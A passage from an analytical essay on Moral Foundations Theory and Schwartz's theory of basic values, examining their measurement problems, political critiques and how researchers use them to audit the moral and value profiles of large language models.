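| Loyalty | Forming cohesive coalitions | Sports teams, nations | Patriotism, self-sacrifice |
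| Authority | Getting on within hierarchies | Bosses, respected professionals | Obedience, deference |
| Purity | Avoiding infectious disease | Immigration, unconventional sex | Chastity, piety, cleanliness |

Care and fairness are the individualizing foundations, because they protect individuals. Loyalty, authority and purity are the binding foundations, because they hold groups together. (Many papers call purity "sanctity".)

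Graham and colleagues sum up the theory in four claims, and accept that they would have to abandon it if any one of the claims failed. They hold that the foundations are innate, which they define as "organized in advance of experience". In an experiment they cite, young rhesus monkeys with no fear of snakes learned to fear them after a single viewing of a video in which an adult monkey reacted fearfully to a plastic snake. Monkeys that saw an adult react the same way to plastic flowers did not learn to fear flowers. On this view, humans are similarly predisposed to learn some moral lessons more easily than others.

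Children then learn from their culture. A girl in a traditional Hindu household who often bows to her elders develops quick, specific feelings about rank that a girl in a secular American family may never acquire. Graham and colleagues also claim that moral judgments usually begin as rapid intuitions, and that people reason mostly to justify these intuitions to others. Their last claim, pluralism, is that evolution left us with several sets of moral reactions because our ancestors faced several different social problems.

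In 2011, Christopher Suhler and Patricia Churchland argued that the claim of innateness is mere "hand waving" unless it fits with evidence from genetics, neurobiology and developmental psychology. Haidt and Joseph replied with a more detailed account of how innate moral mechanisms might work. Graham and colleagues concede that the earlier account was vague, but they refuse to name genes or brain circuits. They point out that nobody could find a set of genes that explained even 5% of the variation in people's height, which depends much less on culture than loyalty does. Geneticists have since explained far more of that variation, which weakens the comparison, but a trait can still be innate before anyone has found its genes.

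The evidence for innateness is also uneven across the list. Graham and colleagues set out five criteria for a foundation, one of which is evidence of innate preparedness. They could cite studies of both infants and other primates for care, fairness and loyalty, but only primate studies for authority and neither kind for purity. Innate tendencies are also not necessarily good. Graham and colleagues say that it is much easier to teach children to want revenge than to love their enemies.

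### What the questionnaires ask

In an early online survey, 1,613 people rated how relevant 15 considerations were when they decided whether something was right or wrong. The considerations included whether someone was harmed, whether someone betrayed their group and whether someone did something disgusting. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire of 2011 kept this format and added a second part, in which people say how far they agree with moral statements. In 2015, Scott Clifford and colleagues published an alternative, the Moral Foundations Vignettes, which describe small offences for people to rate from "not at all wrong" to "extremely wrong". In one vignette, a girl ignores her father's orders and takes the car after her curfew.

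*Morality beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023) used data from 25 populations to write the current questionnaire. It splits fairness into equality, which means treating people alike, and proportionality, which means giving them what they have earned. Ravi Iyer, one of the theory's developers, had noticed by 2009 that the earlier fairness questions were mostly about equality.

The split matters for measuring political differences. According to UK Values' *Moral foundations theory and its implications for the World Values Survey*, progressives prioritize care and especially equality, conservatives consider all six foundations important, and proportionality is common ground between them. A conservative who thinks it unfair to pay lazy and hard-working people the same could therefore score low on fairness in the old questionnaire and high on proportionality in the new one, even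 if his views had not changed.

### From what people moralise to what is moral

Haidt and Graham wrote *When Morality Opposes Justice* (2007) for social justice researchers, whom they assumed to be mostly liberal. Psychologists had defined morality as a matter of harm, rights and justice. Lawrence Kohlberg, who founded modern moral psychology, treated deference to authority as a stage that children outgrow on the way to a proper understanding of justice. Under this definition, people who oppose gay marriage because of tradition or scripture have no moral reason for their view, so researchers looked for explanations in fear, prejudice or self-interest.

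Haidt and Graham argued that this definition leaves out much of what people around the world consider moral. The Old Testament, the Koran, Confucius and most ethnographies of non-Western societies discuss at length loyalty, respect for elders, and rules about food and sex. Haidt and Graham also had coders rate four years of abstracts from the journal they were writing in. Of these, 78% dealt with fairness and 65% with harm, while only one mentioned purity. Abstracts that discussed the binding concerns tended to associate them with vice.

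This is good evidence that many people moralise loyalty, authority and purity, and that psychologists had been describing only part of human morality. But calling loyalty a moral concern on a par with fairness can mean several things. Surveys can show that people treat both as matters of right and wrong. Studies of infants and primates can help to show whether both develop from innate intuitions. Neither can show that both deserve weight when we decide what to do, because a moral view can be sincere, or even innate, and still be wrong.

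Haidt and Graham mostly respect this difference. They deny wanting journals to praise favouritism or inequality. They explain sympathetically why conservatives fear gay marriage, but predict that allowing gay couples to marry will make marriage better and stronger. The 2013 chapter describes the whole project as "descriptive, not normative".

Some of their wording goes further, such as the claim that justice is "literally half of morality for liberals" but only a fifth for conservatives. In a footnote, they say that this is true only conceptually, and that justice may even be the most important idea in conservatives' everyday judgments. They also ask why "the moral domain has shrunk" in a minority of cultures, and "shrunk" suggests a loss. Kohlberg would have described the same difference as progress, and a more neutral writer could say that these cultures now leave some matters to personal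 choice.

In *‘The Righteous Mind,’ by Jonathan Haidt* (2012), a New York Times review of Haidt's popular book on the theory, William Saletan read Haidt as telling the left that conservatives are "more broad-minded than liberals" about morality and "serve a more varied diet". Haidt's own words support this reading. He wrote that conservatives expect the world without countries or religion in John Lennon's "Imagine" to descend into hell, and added, "I think conservatives are on to something." Another review, *The limits of Haidt* (2015), describes the book's aim as "not just explanatory but also prescriptive", because Haidt wanted readers to give up their political animosity once they understood where it came from.

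### Jost's objection and the replies

John Jost, a political psychologist at New York University, told Parry (2012) that Haidt's map of moral values risks putting "a smiley face on authoritarianism". The Monkey Cage's *Jost Haidt* (2012) quotes at length from Jost's review of Haidt's book, where he explains his reasoning. Haidt had complained that psychologists "explain away" conservatism by tracing it to fear of change or strict parents. Jost replied that explaining a belief is different from explaining it away, because what causes a belief is a separate question from whether it is valid, and that someone can sincerely hold a belief rooted in childhood.

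Jost and his co-authors then studied the causes. *Moral “foundations” as the product of motivated social cognition* (Strupp-Levitsky, Noorbaloochi and colleagues, 2020) builds on a 2014 study in which Kugler, Jost and Noorbaloochi measured two further traits. Right-wing authoritarianism combines submission to authority with hostility towards people who break conventions, and social dominance orientation is a preference for hierarchy between groups. Conservatives scored higher than liberals on the binding foundations, and differences in authoritarianism statistically accounted for this. Liberals' higher scores on care and fairness went with a weaker preference for dominance. *Mapping the connections between politics and morality* (Federico and colleagues, 2013) found the same pairing of traits and foundations.

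"Statistically accounted for" means roughly that the gap in binding scores shrinks when researchers compare liberals and conservatives who are equally authoritarian. This finding is less informative than it sounds, because questionnaires on authoritarianism and the questions on authority and purity both ask about obedience and tradition, so they partly measure the same thing.

The findings from 2020 are more independent. Among 225 students, empathy correlated with care (.40) and fairness (.28) but hardly at all with the binding foundations (.07). The binding foundations correlated with a need for firm answers (.35) and with anxiety about death (.28). Strupp-Levitsky and colleagues also cite evidence that people who score high on the binding foundations are more prejudiced against outsiders and more inclined to blame rape victims, while people who score high on care and fairness are more likely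 to give to charity.

They conclude that there is no evidence that the binding concerns are "genuinely moral", and accuse Haidt and Graham of "argument by assertion". That accusation is fair if Haidt and Graham meant that loyalty and purity deserve respect. But if they meant that people *treat* loyalty and purity as moral, then what people say is moral is the evidence a researcher needs. A link with prejudice doesn't show that a concern is not moral either, since a strong sense of justice can also make people vengeful.

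The critics also make a value judgment that they need to defend. They report that people who hold binding concerns score lower on Kohlbergian tests of moral sophistication, and they treat this as evidence that those concerns are not genuinely moral. But the tests rank reasoning about existing social norms below reasoning about justice, so their design makes anyone who moralises authority likely to score lower. Strupp-Levitsky and colleagues also relabel the individualizing foundations as "humanizing concerns" in their tables, which makes the other three foundations sound less humane.

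Both sides accept many of the same facts. The 2013 chapter cites a study in which people who saw the world as dangerous relied more on the binding foundations. In 2007, Haidt and Graham had granted that motives such as fear help explain conservatism, but insisted that many of the motives are moral. Graham and colleagues later accepted Jost's main complaint, that calling loyalty, authority and purity "moral" could legitimise jingoism, blind obedience and racism. They called this a valid criticism of some of their writings, including the 2007 paper, which had "blurred the line between the descriptive and the normative".

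The remaining disagreement is partly about the word "moral". A liberal who agrees that loyalty is morally good but ranks it below fairness overrides the valuation, in Taylor's sense, and can still accept all five foundations. Jost tries to undermine the valuation by denying that loyalty and obedience are moral goods.

Peter Hatemi and colleagues followed the same people over time and found that their politics predicted their later moral foundations much better than the reverse. People's scores on the foundations were also less stable than their ideology. One would expect the opposite if the foundations were innate roots of political opinion. An auditor who uses a moral foundations profile may therefore be measuring largely political views.

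### How many moral concerns are there?

The theory's creators never claimed that their list was complete. Haidt and Joseph concentrated on four foundations in 2004 and suggested loyalty only in a footnote. In 2007, Haidt and his colleagues offered a thousand dollars to anyone who could demonstrate a new foundation or show that two should merge. Nobody won the full prize, but three entries received half of it for the strong candidates of liberty (proposed by Jost), efficiency and ownership. Honesty later became another candidate, and Iyer questioned whether separating loyalty from authority was useful.

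Graham and colleagues compare their task to counting planets. Millions of objects orbit the sun, and astronomers have to decide which are important enough to be planets. Graham and colleagues likewise want the foundations "most helpful for understanding" moral disagreement and moral behaviour. This is a sensible aim for a science of political conflict. It also favours concerns on which people differ, because a concern that everybody shared equally would explain few arguments, however much it mattered to them.

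Kurt Gray, Chelsea Schein and others think there is only one moral concern, harm. In their view, people judge an act to be wrong when they perceive someone intentionally harming a victim, even if an outsider can see no victim. The writer Sam Harris gives the example of desecrating a Koran, which believers may expect to bring harm on themselves or their community. On this account, people who condemn the desecration have the same moral concern as people who don't, but different beliefs about what causes harm.

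Graham and colleagues reply that this stretches "harm" to cover anything people think is bad. They also cite experiments in which intent mattered much more to people judging an assault than to people judging incest. The experiments are a good reason to doubt that one process produces every moral judgment, but they don't show that there are five processes.

Oliver Scott Curry's theory of morality as cooperation has seven kinds of morality, each of which solves a problem of living together: love of family, group loyalty, reciprocity, heroism, deference, fairness and respect for property. Purity is not on the list, so someone can see nothing moral in chastity without lacking any of the seven, whereas someone indifferent to heroism lacks one.

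### One respondent under five lists

Suppose Maya rates how relevant eight things are to right and wrong, from 0 to 5. She gives 5 to cruelty, unequal treatment, lying and bullying by the powerful. She gives 4 to taking unearned rewards, and 1 each to betraying one's group, disrespecting authority and degrading one's body. A researcher counts a category as one of Maya's moral concerns if her ratings in it average at least 3.

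| List of concerns | Maya's averages | Concerns she has |
|---|---|---|
| Three ethics (Richard Shweder's scheme, which preceded the foundations) | Autonomy 4.75, community 1, divinity 1 | 1 of 3 |
| The original five foundations | Care 5, fairness 4.5, loyalty 1, authority 1, purity 1 | 2 of 5 |
| The six foundations of 2023 | Care 5, equality 5, proportionality 4, loyalty 1, authority 1, purity 1 | 3 of 6 |
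| The six, plus liberty and honesty, with loyalty and authority merged | Care 5, equality 5, proportionality 4, liberty 5, honesty 5, group and authority 1, purity 1 | 5 of 7 |
| Harm only | Harm 5 | 1 of 1 |

Maya's ratings stay the same, but the share of morality she lacks depends on which list of moral concerns is used. She lacks 67% under Shweder's scheme, 60% under the original five foundations, 29% under the list of seven, and none if morality is only about harm. Nobody has published the list of seven, but the theory's creators were investigating each of the changes that produce it.

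The same arithmetic affects "half of morality", because the fraction depends on how many categories the researcher has made. If liberals have two foundations and conservatives have five, fairness is 1/2 of the liberal foundations and 1/5 of the conservative ones. If fairness counts as two foundations and liberals hold both, along with care, it is 2/3 of the liberal foundations and 2/6 of the conservative ones.

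Paul never has fewer concerns than Maya, however the eight things are grouped, because he rates them all at 3 and so has every concern on every list. A researcher could reverse their order only by counting something else, such as whose suffering matters to people (their family, their compatriots, foreigners, animals). Strupp-Levitsky and colleagues cite evidence that liberals feel empathy for a wider circle of people than conservatives do, and care more about the ethical treatment of animals. Maya might well have four concerns on this count and Paul two, and a reviewer could then describe liberals as the broad-minded ones.

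A low rating may not mean that a concern is absent. Graham and colleagues describe experiments in which liberals reacted more strongly to violations of loyalty, authority and purity in quick, automatic tests than their stated opinions would suggest. Another team found instead that tired or distracted conservatives endorsed these three "binding" foundations less, but two large studies failed to replicate that result.

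### Whether scores compare across groups

A researcher who says that one group cares more about purity than another is comparing the groups' averages. The philosopher Stephen Butterfill writes in lecture notes on moral psychology that this comparison requires scalar invariance, a strict form of measurement invariance. The looser metric invariance lets researchers compare how widely people vary within each group.

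Two groups can care equally about purity and still differ in how they rate a question about whether an act would offend God. Suppose ratings rise with concern for purity at the same rate in both groups, so metric invariance holds. If the second group is more religious and its members rate the question one point higher at every level of concern for purity, their average is higher for a reason unrelated to purity, so scalar invariance fails.

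Don Davis and colleagues found metric but not scalar invariance when they compared Black and White Americans. They also reported that the link between conservatism and the binding foundations did not replicate well in Black samples. Butterfill lists a similar failure of scalar invariance between Americans and Iranians. Iurino and Saucier tested the questionnaire in 27 countries and raised doubts about its structure and invariance, though they acknowledged limits in their sample and methods.

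Doğruyol, Alper and Yilmaz (2019), in *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable*, were more positive. In data from 30 societies, they found support for at least five distinct moral concerns, but individual questions were tied more closely to those concerns in some societies than in others. So people in many places may share the five concerns, but the questionnaire may still be a poor way to rank them.

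The 2023 questionnaire draws on a wider range of populations, but PsyPost's *Decoding morality across cultures* (2024) reports that its data, collected in seven languages, come only from people educated enough to complete a survey online. If researchers can't safely compare the average scores of Black and White Americans on the older version, they have even less reason to trust a comparison between Americans and a chatbot.

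### Audits of language models

Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, gave 116 of Clifford's vignettes to 21 models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. The models rated each act from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong). For most models, Kirgis averaged ten answers to each vignette. For some, he could instead use the probabilities the model assigned to its three most likely answers. He used the average ratings from Clifford's American respondents as the baseline for the audit.

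For each company and foundation, Kirgis calculated

Δ = average of (model's rating − average human rating).

If a model rates two acts of disloyalty at 1 and 2, and people gave them 2 and 2.4 on average, then Δ = (−1 − 0.4)/2 = −0.7. A negative Δ means that the model rates disloyalty less harshly than people do.

The models ranked the kinds of offence in broadly the same order as people did. On average, they rated violations of care, fairness and liberty as more severe than the human sample did, and violations of loyalty, authority and purity as less severe. The largest gap was on loyalty, especially for OpenAI's models. Within almost every company, larger and more capable models were further from the human average than smaller ones. Kirgis calls this drift "(possibly) concerning", and writes that most models "overvalue liberal foundations and undervalue conservative foundations" relative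 to his baseline.

The words "relative to my baseline" make this the kind of conditional statement Peters recommends, but "overvalue" still implies a mistake. Kirgis acknowledges other limits, such as having one human sample and few questions. He also suggests that loyalty often conflicts with honesty, which companies train into their models directly. In one loyalty vignette, an employee jokes with competitors about his company's bad year. A model that is lenient about this may have learned to value candour, but an auditor can't tell from a loyalty score whether it did.

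Kirgis also tested whether the foundations group together in models as the theory predicts. Loyalty, authority and purity rose and fell together across models. Care and fairness did not, and care was instead closely related to authority and purity. So an auditor who averages care and fairness into one "individualizing" score for a model is combining two concerns that may be largely unrelated.

A human baseline does help separate a model's moral priorities from differences in how serious the vignettes are. In *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines*, Oliver, Crawley and colleagues put 90 vignettes to six models five times each, without a human sample. On average, the models rated fairness violations most harshly (2.86 out of 4) and loyalty violations most mildly (1.50). This gap would show that the models give loyalty less weight than fairness only if the acts of disloyalty were as serious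 as the acts of cheating. Kirgis found that people and models rank the offences similarly, which suggests that some of the gap comes from the vignettes.

Loyalty, the foundation on which models differ most from people, was also hard to measure, because models' ratings of it were among the least consistent from one run to the next. On a stability statistic where 1 is perfect, every model scored between .60 and .90 for purity but at most .57 for loyalty, with Gemini 2.0 Flash at only .05. Oliver and colleagues also cite earlier work in which models' answers to the Moral Foundations Questionnaire did not correlate with their ratings of vignettes.

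Jotautaitė, Phuong and colleagues (2025), in *From Stability to Inconsistency*, asked models to choose what to do in 1,079 dilemmas, each with six options, one for each of six moral foundations. Every model mostly chose care or fairness and rarely purity or loyalty. But when the researchers offered one option at a time, GPT-4o agreed comparatively often with the purity option it had passed over. One would expect the same of anyone who thinks purity matters but care usually matters more. Because a forced choice records only the option chosen, an auditor who counts these choices can mistake a low priority for a missing concern.

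GPT-4o also wrote the dilemmas and graded their quality, and Jotautaitė and colleagues say that it was harder to write equally compelling options for some foundations, such as purity. They describe the models' shared profile as close to that of WEIRD countries, which is a comparison, but they also call it "a systematic bias", which assumes a view about what profile an unbiased model would have.

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) recorded the internal activity of 14 models (the numbers a model computes while processing text) in response to vignettes about each foundation. Different foundations corresponded to different directions in that activity, and pushing the activity along one of these directions changed the model's moral judgments in predictable ways. Yu and colleagues take this as support for pluralism over a single dimension of harm.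 The results do show that the models distinguish between kinds of wrongdoing. But the researchers sorted the vignettes into foundations beforehand. A model that can distinguish betrayal from cruelty might also distinguish heroism from respect for property, so the results don't rule out Curry's seven.

### What "unbalanced" presupposes

An auditor who reads these results might call the models' moral profile unbalanced. That judgment requires a standard of balance, and the theory offers two that sound alike.

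One standard is an even profile, with equal reliance on every foundation. In Haidt and Graham's survey, people who described themselves as extremely conservative came closest to this. The standard therefore treats extreme conservatives as balanced and liberals as unbalanced, without any argument about whether purity should matter as much as cruelty. Whether a profile is even also depends on which foundations are listed. Kirgis included liberty, and his models were harsher than people on three of six foundations. Without liberty, the same ratings would have made them harsher on two of five. If an auditor gave equality and proportionality each the same weight as the other foundations, fairness would count twice.

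The other standard is the human average, which raises general questions about which population to use and why. A particular difficulty with this theory is that the average depends on the mix of liberals and conservatives in the sample. If a country's voters moved to the left, an unchanged model would count as less unbalanced. Kirgis's human ratings were already about ten years old when he used them.

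Neither standard follows from the theory as its creators now describe it, because a purely descriptive account of morality doesn't define a correct profile. Someone who agrees with Jost could welcome Kirgis's finding about larger models, because the more capable ones put less weight on obedience and group loyalty. Someone who agrees with Haidt that conservatives are right about something could see the same models as becoming less representative of half the electorate. Kirgis leaves the choice open and asks, "What do we want the moral foundations of LLMs to be?" A developer who retrains a model to close the gap has answered that question, even if no one at the company discussed it.

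## Schwartz's theory of basic values and its circle of trade-offs

Researchers usually score each of Schwartz's basic values relative to the respondent's other answers, so a higher score on one value means a lower score on another. This means nobody can score high on all of them, although a person can score high on all five moral foundations. Schwartz had a theoretical reason for this scoring, because he thought values guide behaviour mainly when they compete.

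### Ten goals from three requirements

In *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, Schwartz defines a value as a desirable goal that applies across situations, varies in importance and serves as a guiding principle in someone's life. Honesty counts as a value because it can matter in business, sport and friendship, while support for a particular tax is only an attitude.

Schwartz derived his list of values from three requirements he considers universal. People have bodily needs, they have to coordinate with one another, and their groups have to survive. Conformity comes from the requirements of coordination and group survival, since people who never restrain their impulses will hurt others and break up the group. Self-direction comes from the individual's need for mastery and from the need for some independence in dealing with others.

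| Value | Goal | Higher-order group | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Openness to change | 4.42 |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty, challenge | Openness to change | 3.08 |
| Hedonism | Pleasure | Between openness and self-enhancement | 3.73 |
| Achievement | Success by society's standards | Self-enhancement | 3.85 |
| Power | Status, control over people and resources | Self-enhancement | 2.35 |
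| Security | Safety and stability | Conservation | 4.38 |
| Conformity | Not upsetting others or breaking norms | Conservation | 4.19 |
| Tradition | Accepting the customs of one's culture or religion | Conservation | 2.85 |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people one is close to | Self-transcendence | 4.72 |
| Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature | Self-transcendence | 4.42 |

The ratings are averages from 13 countries, on a scale from −1 (opposed to my values) to 7 (of supreme importance). The rows follow the order of the circle, so universalism in the bottom row is also next to self-direction in the top row.

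Several of these goals are not moral concerns. Someone can want excitement or wealth without thinking that anyone ought to want it. The European Social Survey's *Findings from the Human Values Scale* nevertheless describes Schwartz's questions as a way to understand respondents' "moral values". An auditor who accepts that description will treat a chatbot's low score for stimulation as a fact about its ethics.

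Neighbours on the circle are compatible because the same action can serve both. Winning a promotion, for example, brings both success and authority. Opposites conflict because an action that serves one tends to obstruct the other. Someone chasing the promotion may have no time for a friend in trouble. Schwartz, in *Basic Human Values*, illustrates this with an experiment in which 90 students in Israel divided money between themselves and an unnamed member of their group. The cooperative choice was to give up a little and let the other person have the most. Among students who rated benevolence high and power low, 87% cooperated. In each of the other three groups, including the students who rated both values high, only 35% to 43% did. The percentages are rough because each group was small, but they suggest that students who valued benevolence were less likely to cooperate if they also valued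 power.

### Finding the circle in the data

Researchers look for the circle with multidimensional scaling, which turns correlations into a map. If people who rate power highly also tend to rate achievement highly, the method places those two values close together. If the people who care most about power care least about universalism, it places power and universalism far apart. Schwartz reports that analyses of 210 samples from 67 countries, with 64,271 respondents, support the ten values and their circular order.

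This is more cross-cultural evidence than the other three frameworks have for their structure, although the data don't fit the theory perfectly. In a few samples, including some from Fiji, Nigeria and Uganda, several values could not be separated from each other. Schwartz thought the original survey was too abstract for people with little Western-style schooling, and developed the portraits partly for them. The portraits worked better, but in about half of the samples that used them, universalism and benevolence swapped places on the circle.

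Schwartz compares the circle to a colour wheel, on which people can draw the line between blue and green in different places. He wrote in 1992 that his own "partitioning of the space is arbitrary". In *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (2012), Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues redrew the lines to make 19 values and tested them on 6,059 people in ten countries. They split universalism into three values (concern for equality and justice, protection of nature, and tolerance) but kept stimulation as one. They also separated humility from tradition and added "face", the wish to maintain one's public image.

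The number of values the circle is divided into can change the result of an audit. Suppose Model A rates everything to do with universalism one point higher than a human sample does, and Model B does the same for stimulation. If the auditor averages the differences across ten values, both models are 1/10 = 0.10 points from the sample. If the auditor scores the same answers on 19 values, three of which cover universalism and one stimulation, A is 3/19 ≈ 0.16 points away and B is 1/19 ≈ 0.05, so A looks three times as far from the sample as B.

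Critics of the measurements point to low reliability. Cronbach's alpha, a common measure of reliability, rises towards 1 as answers to questions about the same value correlate more strongly. GESIS, a German social science institute, reports alphas of only .40 for tradition and .48 for power across all countries for the 21-question version in the European Social Survey. The defence is that the designers chose varied questions to cover each value broadly, and such questions correlate less. Schwartz and colleagues accept that this caused problems, and wrote narrower questions for the 19 values. For an auditor who uses the short scale, a small gap on tradition is weak evidence of a real difference.

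### Subtracting the average

Some people call nearly everything important and others hardly anything. One correction that Schwartz offers, now common practice among value researchers, is centring, which means subtracting each respondent's average rating from each of their scores. If rᵢ is the rating of value i and k is the number of values, the centred score is

cᵢ = rᵢ − (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_k)/k.

Suppose Nora and Tom read portraits for four of the values and rate how much the person in each portrait is like them, from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me).

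| Value | Nora's rating | Tom's rating | Nora, centred | Tom, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 6 | 2 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Self-direction | 6 | 2 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Security | 5 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Power | 5 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Subtracting Nora's average of 5.5 from her ratings and Tom's average of 1.5 from his gives identical centred profiles. Yet Nora says she is like someone who wants to be rich and in charge, and Tom says he is unlike someone who wants to help the people around him.

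Schwartz's defence is that Nora may simply tend to give high ratings. He adds that behaviour depends on trade-offs, so researchers should measure the relative importance of a person's values. If Nora and Tom each had to choose between helping a friend and gaining influence, he would expect them to make the same choice. This assumes that a person's average rating contains no useful information about their values.

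Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, doubt this. They suggest that a high average may mean someone is more "value-guided" in general. In data from 54,673 European adults, people with higher averages were more likely to feel that their lives had a sense of direction (a correlation of .22) and to feel positive about themselves (.24). People who pick the favourable answer to every question would produce the same correlations, so this evidence isn't decisive. Borg and Bardi leave open whether researchers should centre, but they think it premature to discard the average routinely.

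Centring also makes values look more opposed than they do in the raw ratings. In the six samples that Borg and Bardi analysed, between 76% and 100% of the raw correlations among the ten values were positive. After centring, each person's scores add up to zero, so some correlations have to be negative. If the k scores vary equally, their average correlation must be

−1/(k − 1),

which is −.11 for ten values, even if everyone answered at random. The order of the circle is not an artefact of this arithmetic, because Borg and Bardi found the same order in the raw ratings. But "opposite" values in the raw data are often values that go together less than others do, rather than values that people choose between.

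The assumption matters more for language models, because a model trained to be agreeable may endorse nearly everything. If a model rates nine values at 6 and power at 5, its average is 5.9, so its centred score is −0.9 for power and +0.1 for every other value. An auditor who publishes only this profile of centred scores would report that the model plays down power, although it answered "like me". A model that rates every value 6 and a model that rates every value 1 both get a profile of zeros, even though the first endorses all the values and the second rejects them, which may be the most important difference between the two. Reporting the average next to the profile preserves this difference.

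### A ranking that most nations share

Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, looked for similarities in how people rank the values, which psychologists had mostly used to study differences. They used samples of the general population in 13 nations, teachers in 56 and students in 54. Benevolence, self-direction and universalism ranked highest almost everywhere, and power ranked lowest. They correlated each sample's average ratings of the ten values with the international average, and the correlation was at least .80 in 83% of the samples.

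The clearest exceptions were Black African samples and students in Fiji, who rated conformity highest and self-direction unusually low. Ugandan students had the lowest correlation, at .57. Schwartz and Bardi suggest that people who grow up in large, crowded, hierarchical households need firm rules to get along. They also admit that some of these samples gave less reliable data.

Groups whose value ratings correlate highly with the average can still differ greatly from it and from each other. Singapore's teachers and American students both correlate at .89 with the average for their occupation. But Schwartz and Bardi describe the average Singaporean teacher as very conservative, with security, conformity and tradition all about one standard deviation above the teachers' norm. The American students were 1.7 standard deviations above the students' norm on achievement and 1.7 below it on universalism.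 The two groups' ratings correlate at only .47 with each other. A correlation of .85 between a model's ranking and the human ranking therefore doesn't show which humans the model resembles.

Schwartz and Bardi use the international average as a "normative baseline" to find what is distinctive about a group. They mean "normative" in the statistical sense, like the norms for a personality test, but readers could easily mistake the baseline for a standard that people ought to meet. Schwartz and Bardi's own description of Americans comes close to a reproach, since they cite analysts who call Americans acquisitive, self-indulgent and insufficiently committed to the good of the community.

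Loewen-Colón thought it good news that most of the nine chatbots he tested scored high on universal care and low on the desire for power. Most human populations share this ranking, so the result doesn't show that chatbots are unusually kind. A strong lean towards universalism isn't politically neutral either. Among 2,849 voters around Rome in 2001, people who valued universalism more were less likely to vote for the centre-right (−.28), while those who valued security more were more likely to (.20).

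Schwartz and Bardi warn that researchers comparing cultures should use dimensions derived from national averages, such as Schwartz's separate scheme, which contrasts "embedded" with "autonomy". The ten values describe differences between individuals. This affects many audits, because an auditor who places a model among countries on the ten values is using them in a way Schwartz advises against.

### What the theory takes for granted

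Schwartz's theory defines values as goals, which is itself a choice. A devout woman may believe that God's commands bind her whether or not she has adopted them as a goal. Schwartz's scheme counts her devotion towards tradition, which he defines as accepting the customs and ideas of one's culture or religion. She could reply that she obeys because the commands are true, and would break with any custom that contradicted them.

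Schwartz and Bardi left 11 of the survey's items out of the scores, including "a spiritual life", "meaning in life" and "true friendship", because these items did not mean the same thing in different cultures. This is a sound reason if the aim is to compare cultures, but leaving them out means that someone can rate a spiritual life above everything else without changing any of their ten scores.

Schwartz tested whether his list was complete by inviting researchers in 18 countries to add values they thought were missing. His team assigned each addition to one of the ten values in advance, and the additions then correlated with those values as expected. If an important value were missing, one would also expect a large empty region in the map of values, but there was none. Schwartz grants that nobody can test completeness definitively. The test was also lenient, because an added value can correlate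 with tradition and still contain something that tradition leaves out. The humility items, for example, had been in the survey from the start, but researchers counted them as tradition until 2012.

Schwartz's list still compares well with older alternatives. Milton Rokeach's survey, which Schwartz built on, has 36 values chosen without a theory. Schwartz points out that it omits power and tradition. He also objects that most of Hofstede's questions concern work. But any fixed list will leave out some values, and some researchers now derive lists from language models' outputs.

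Schwartz and Bardi explain the shared ranking by what values do for a group. They argue that a group most needs cooperation among people who are close, then productive work, then some satisfaction for individuals. They say benevolence ranks first because it supports cooperation, and power ranks last because people who seek it often exploit others. They offer this explanation tentatively, and it is hard to test. Conformity also prevents conflict, but they say it ranks in the middle because it hinders new ideas and personal satisfaction. Where conformity ranks first, they point to large households as the reason.

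Even if the explanation is right, a value can help a group survive without being good. Obedience to masters, for example, helped slave-owning societies run smoothly. Weber's warning about the word "adaptation" applies here, because a reader can easily move from "this value serves an adaptive function" to "people should have this value".

Schwartz (2022) also treats the oppositions as part of the human condition, writing that people everywhere feel torn between openness and conservation and calling the conflict between power and universalism near-universal. There is good evidence that people rarely rank both power and universalism at the top, but someone who wants both isn't necessarily confused. A politician may seek office to reduce inequality, and may need a strong desire for power to get there.

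### Is the circle more neutral than the cultural map?

Schwartz does not identify a direction in which societies tend to move or ought to move. His circle also ranks no value above the others. When each person's scores are centred on their own average, they always add up to zero, so nobody can have a higher total than anyone else. Readers are therefore not tempted to compare people by how many values they endorse, as they are with the foundations in Moral Foundations Theory. A conservative and a liberal can each recognize their own priorities in the ten scores without being told that they lack something.

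The names are less neutral. "Self-transcendence" sounds nobler than "self-enhancement", and in the 2012 version Schwartz and colleagues added an outer ring with two halves. The "growth" half contains universalism, benevolence, self-direction, stimulation and hedonism, which are more likely to motivate people who are free of anxiety. The other half contains power, security, conformity and tradition, and is labeled "self-protection" against anxiety and threat. Most readers would rather grow than protect themselves from anxiety, so the ring has a value slope of the kind Taylor described.

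It also resembles the Inglehart–Welzel contrast between survival and self-expression. Schwartz compared his values with Inglehart's four questions on post-materialism in 11 samples from seven countries. In nine of the samples, people who chose the two post-materialist goals tended to favour self-direction and universalism over power and security. Someone who believes Inglehart's account of progress could therefore see a shift from power and security towards self-direction and universalism as progress.

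Schwartz had doubts about those four questions. He cites a study by Harold Clarke and colleagues in which replacing "fighting rising prices" with "creating more jobs" substantially changed how many people counted as materialists. In Israel, people with conservative values were the keenest to give citizens more say in government, possibly because they opposed the government of the day. His own questions mention no current events, which makes them a better guide to lasting priorities.

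A woman who keeps the Sabbath out of gratitude could reject the claim that tradition is a defence against anxiety, which would undermine, in Taylor's sense, the ring's valuation. She could still accept her ten scores, because the ring isn't used to calculate them. A critic of the cultural map can't separate the scores from the theory as easily, because the theory of human development shaped the choice and naming of the axes on which everyone is scored. Schwartz's scores are therefore the more neutral of the two, provided that the auditor reports the ten or 19 values separately. Schwartz and colleagues also allow researchers to combine the values into two scores, for growth and protection, and an auditor who does that reintroduces the ring's valuation.

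### Do models show the human structure?

*Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?* (Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues, 2025) tested six models, including GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, on the 57-question version of Schwartz's questionnaire, which covers 19 values. Each model answered all the questions within a single session, and the researchers ran 300 sessions for each of five prompts, at two randomness settings. They compared the results with answers from 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups.

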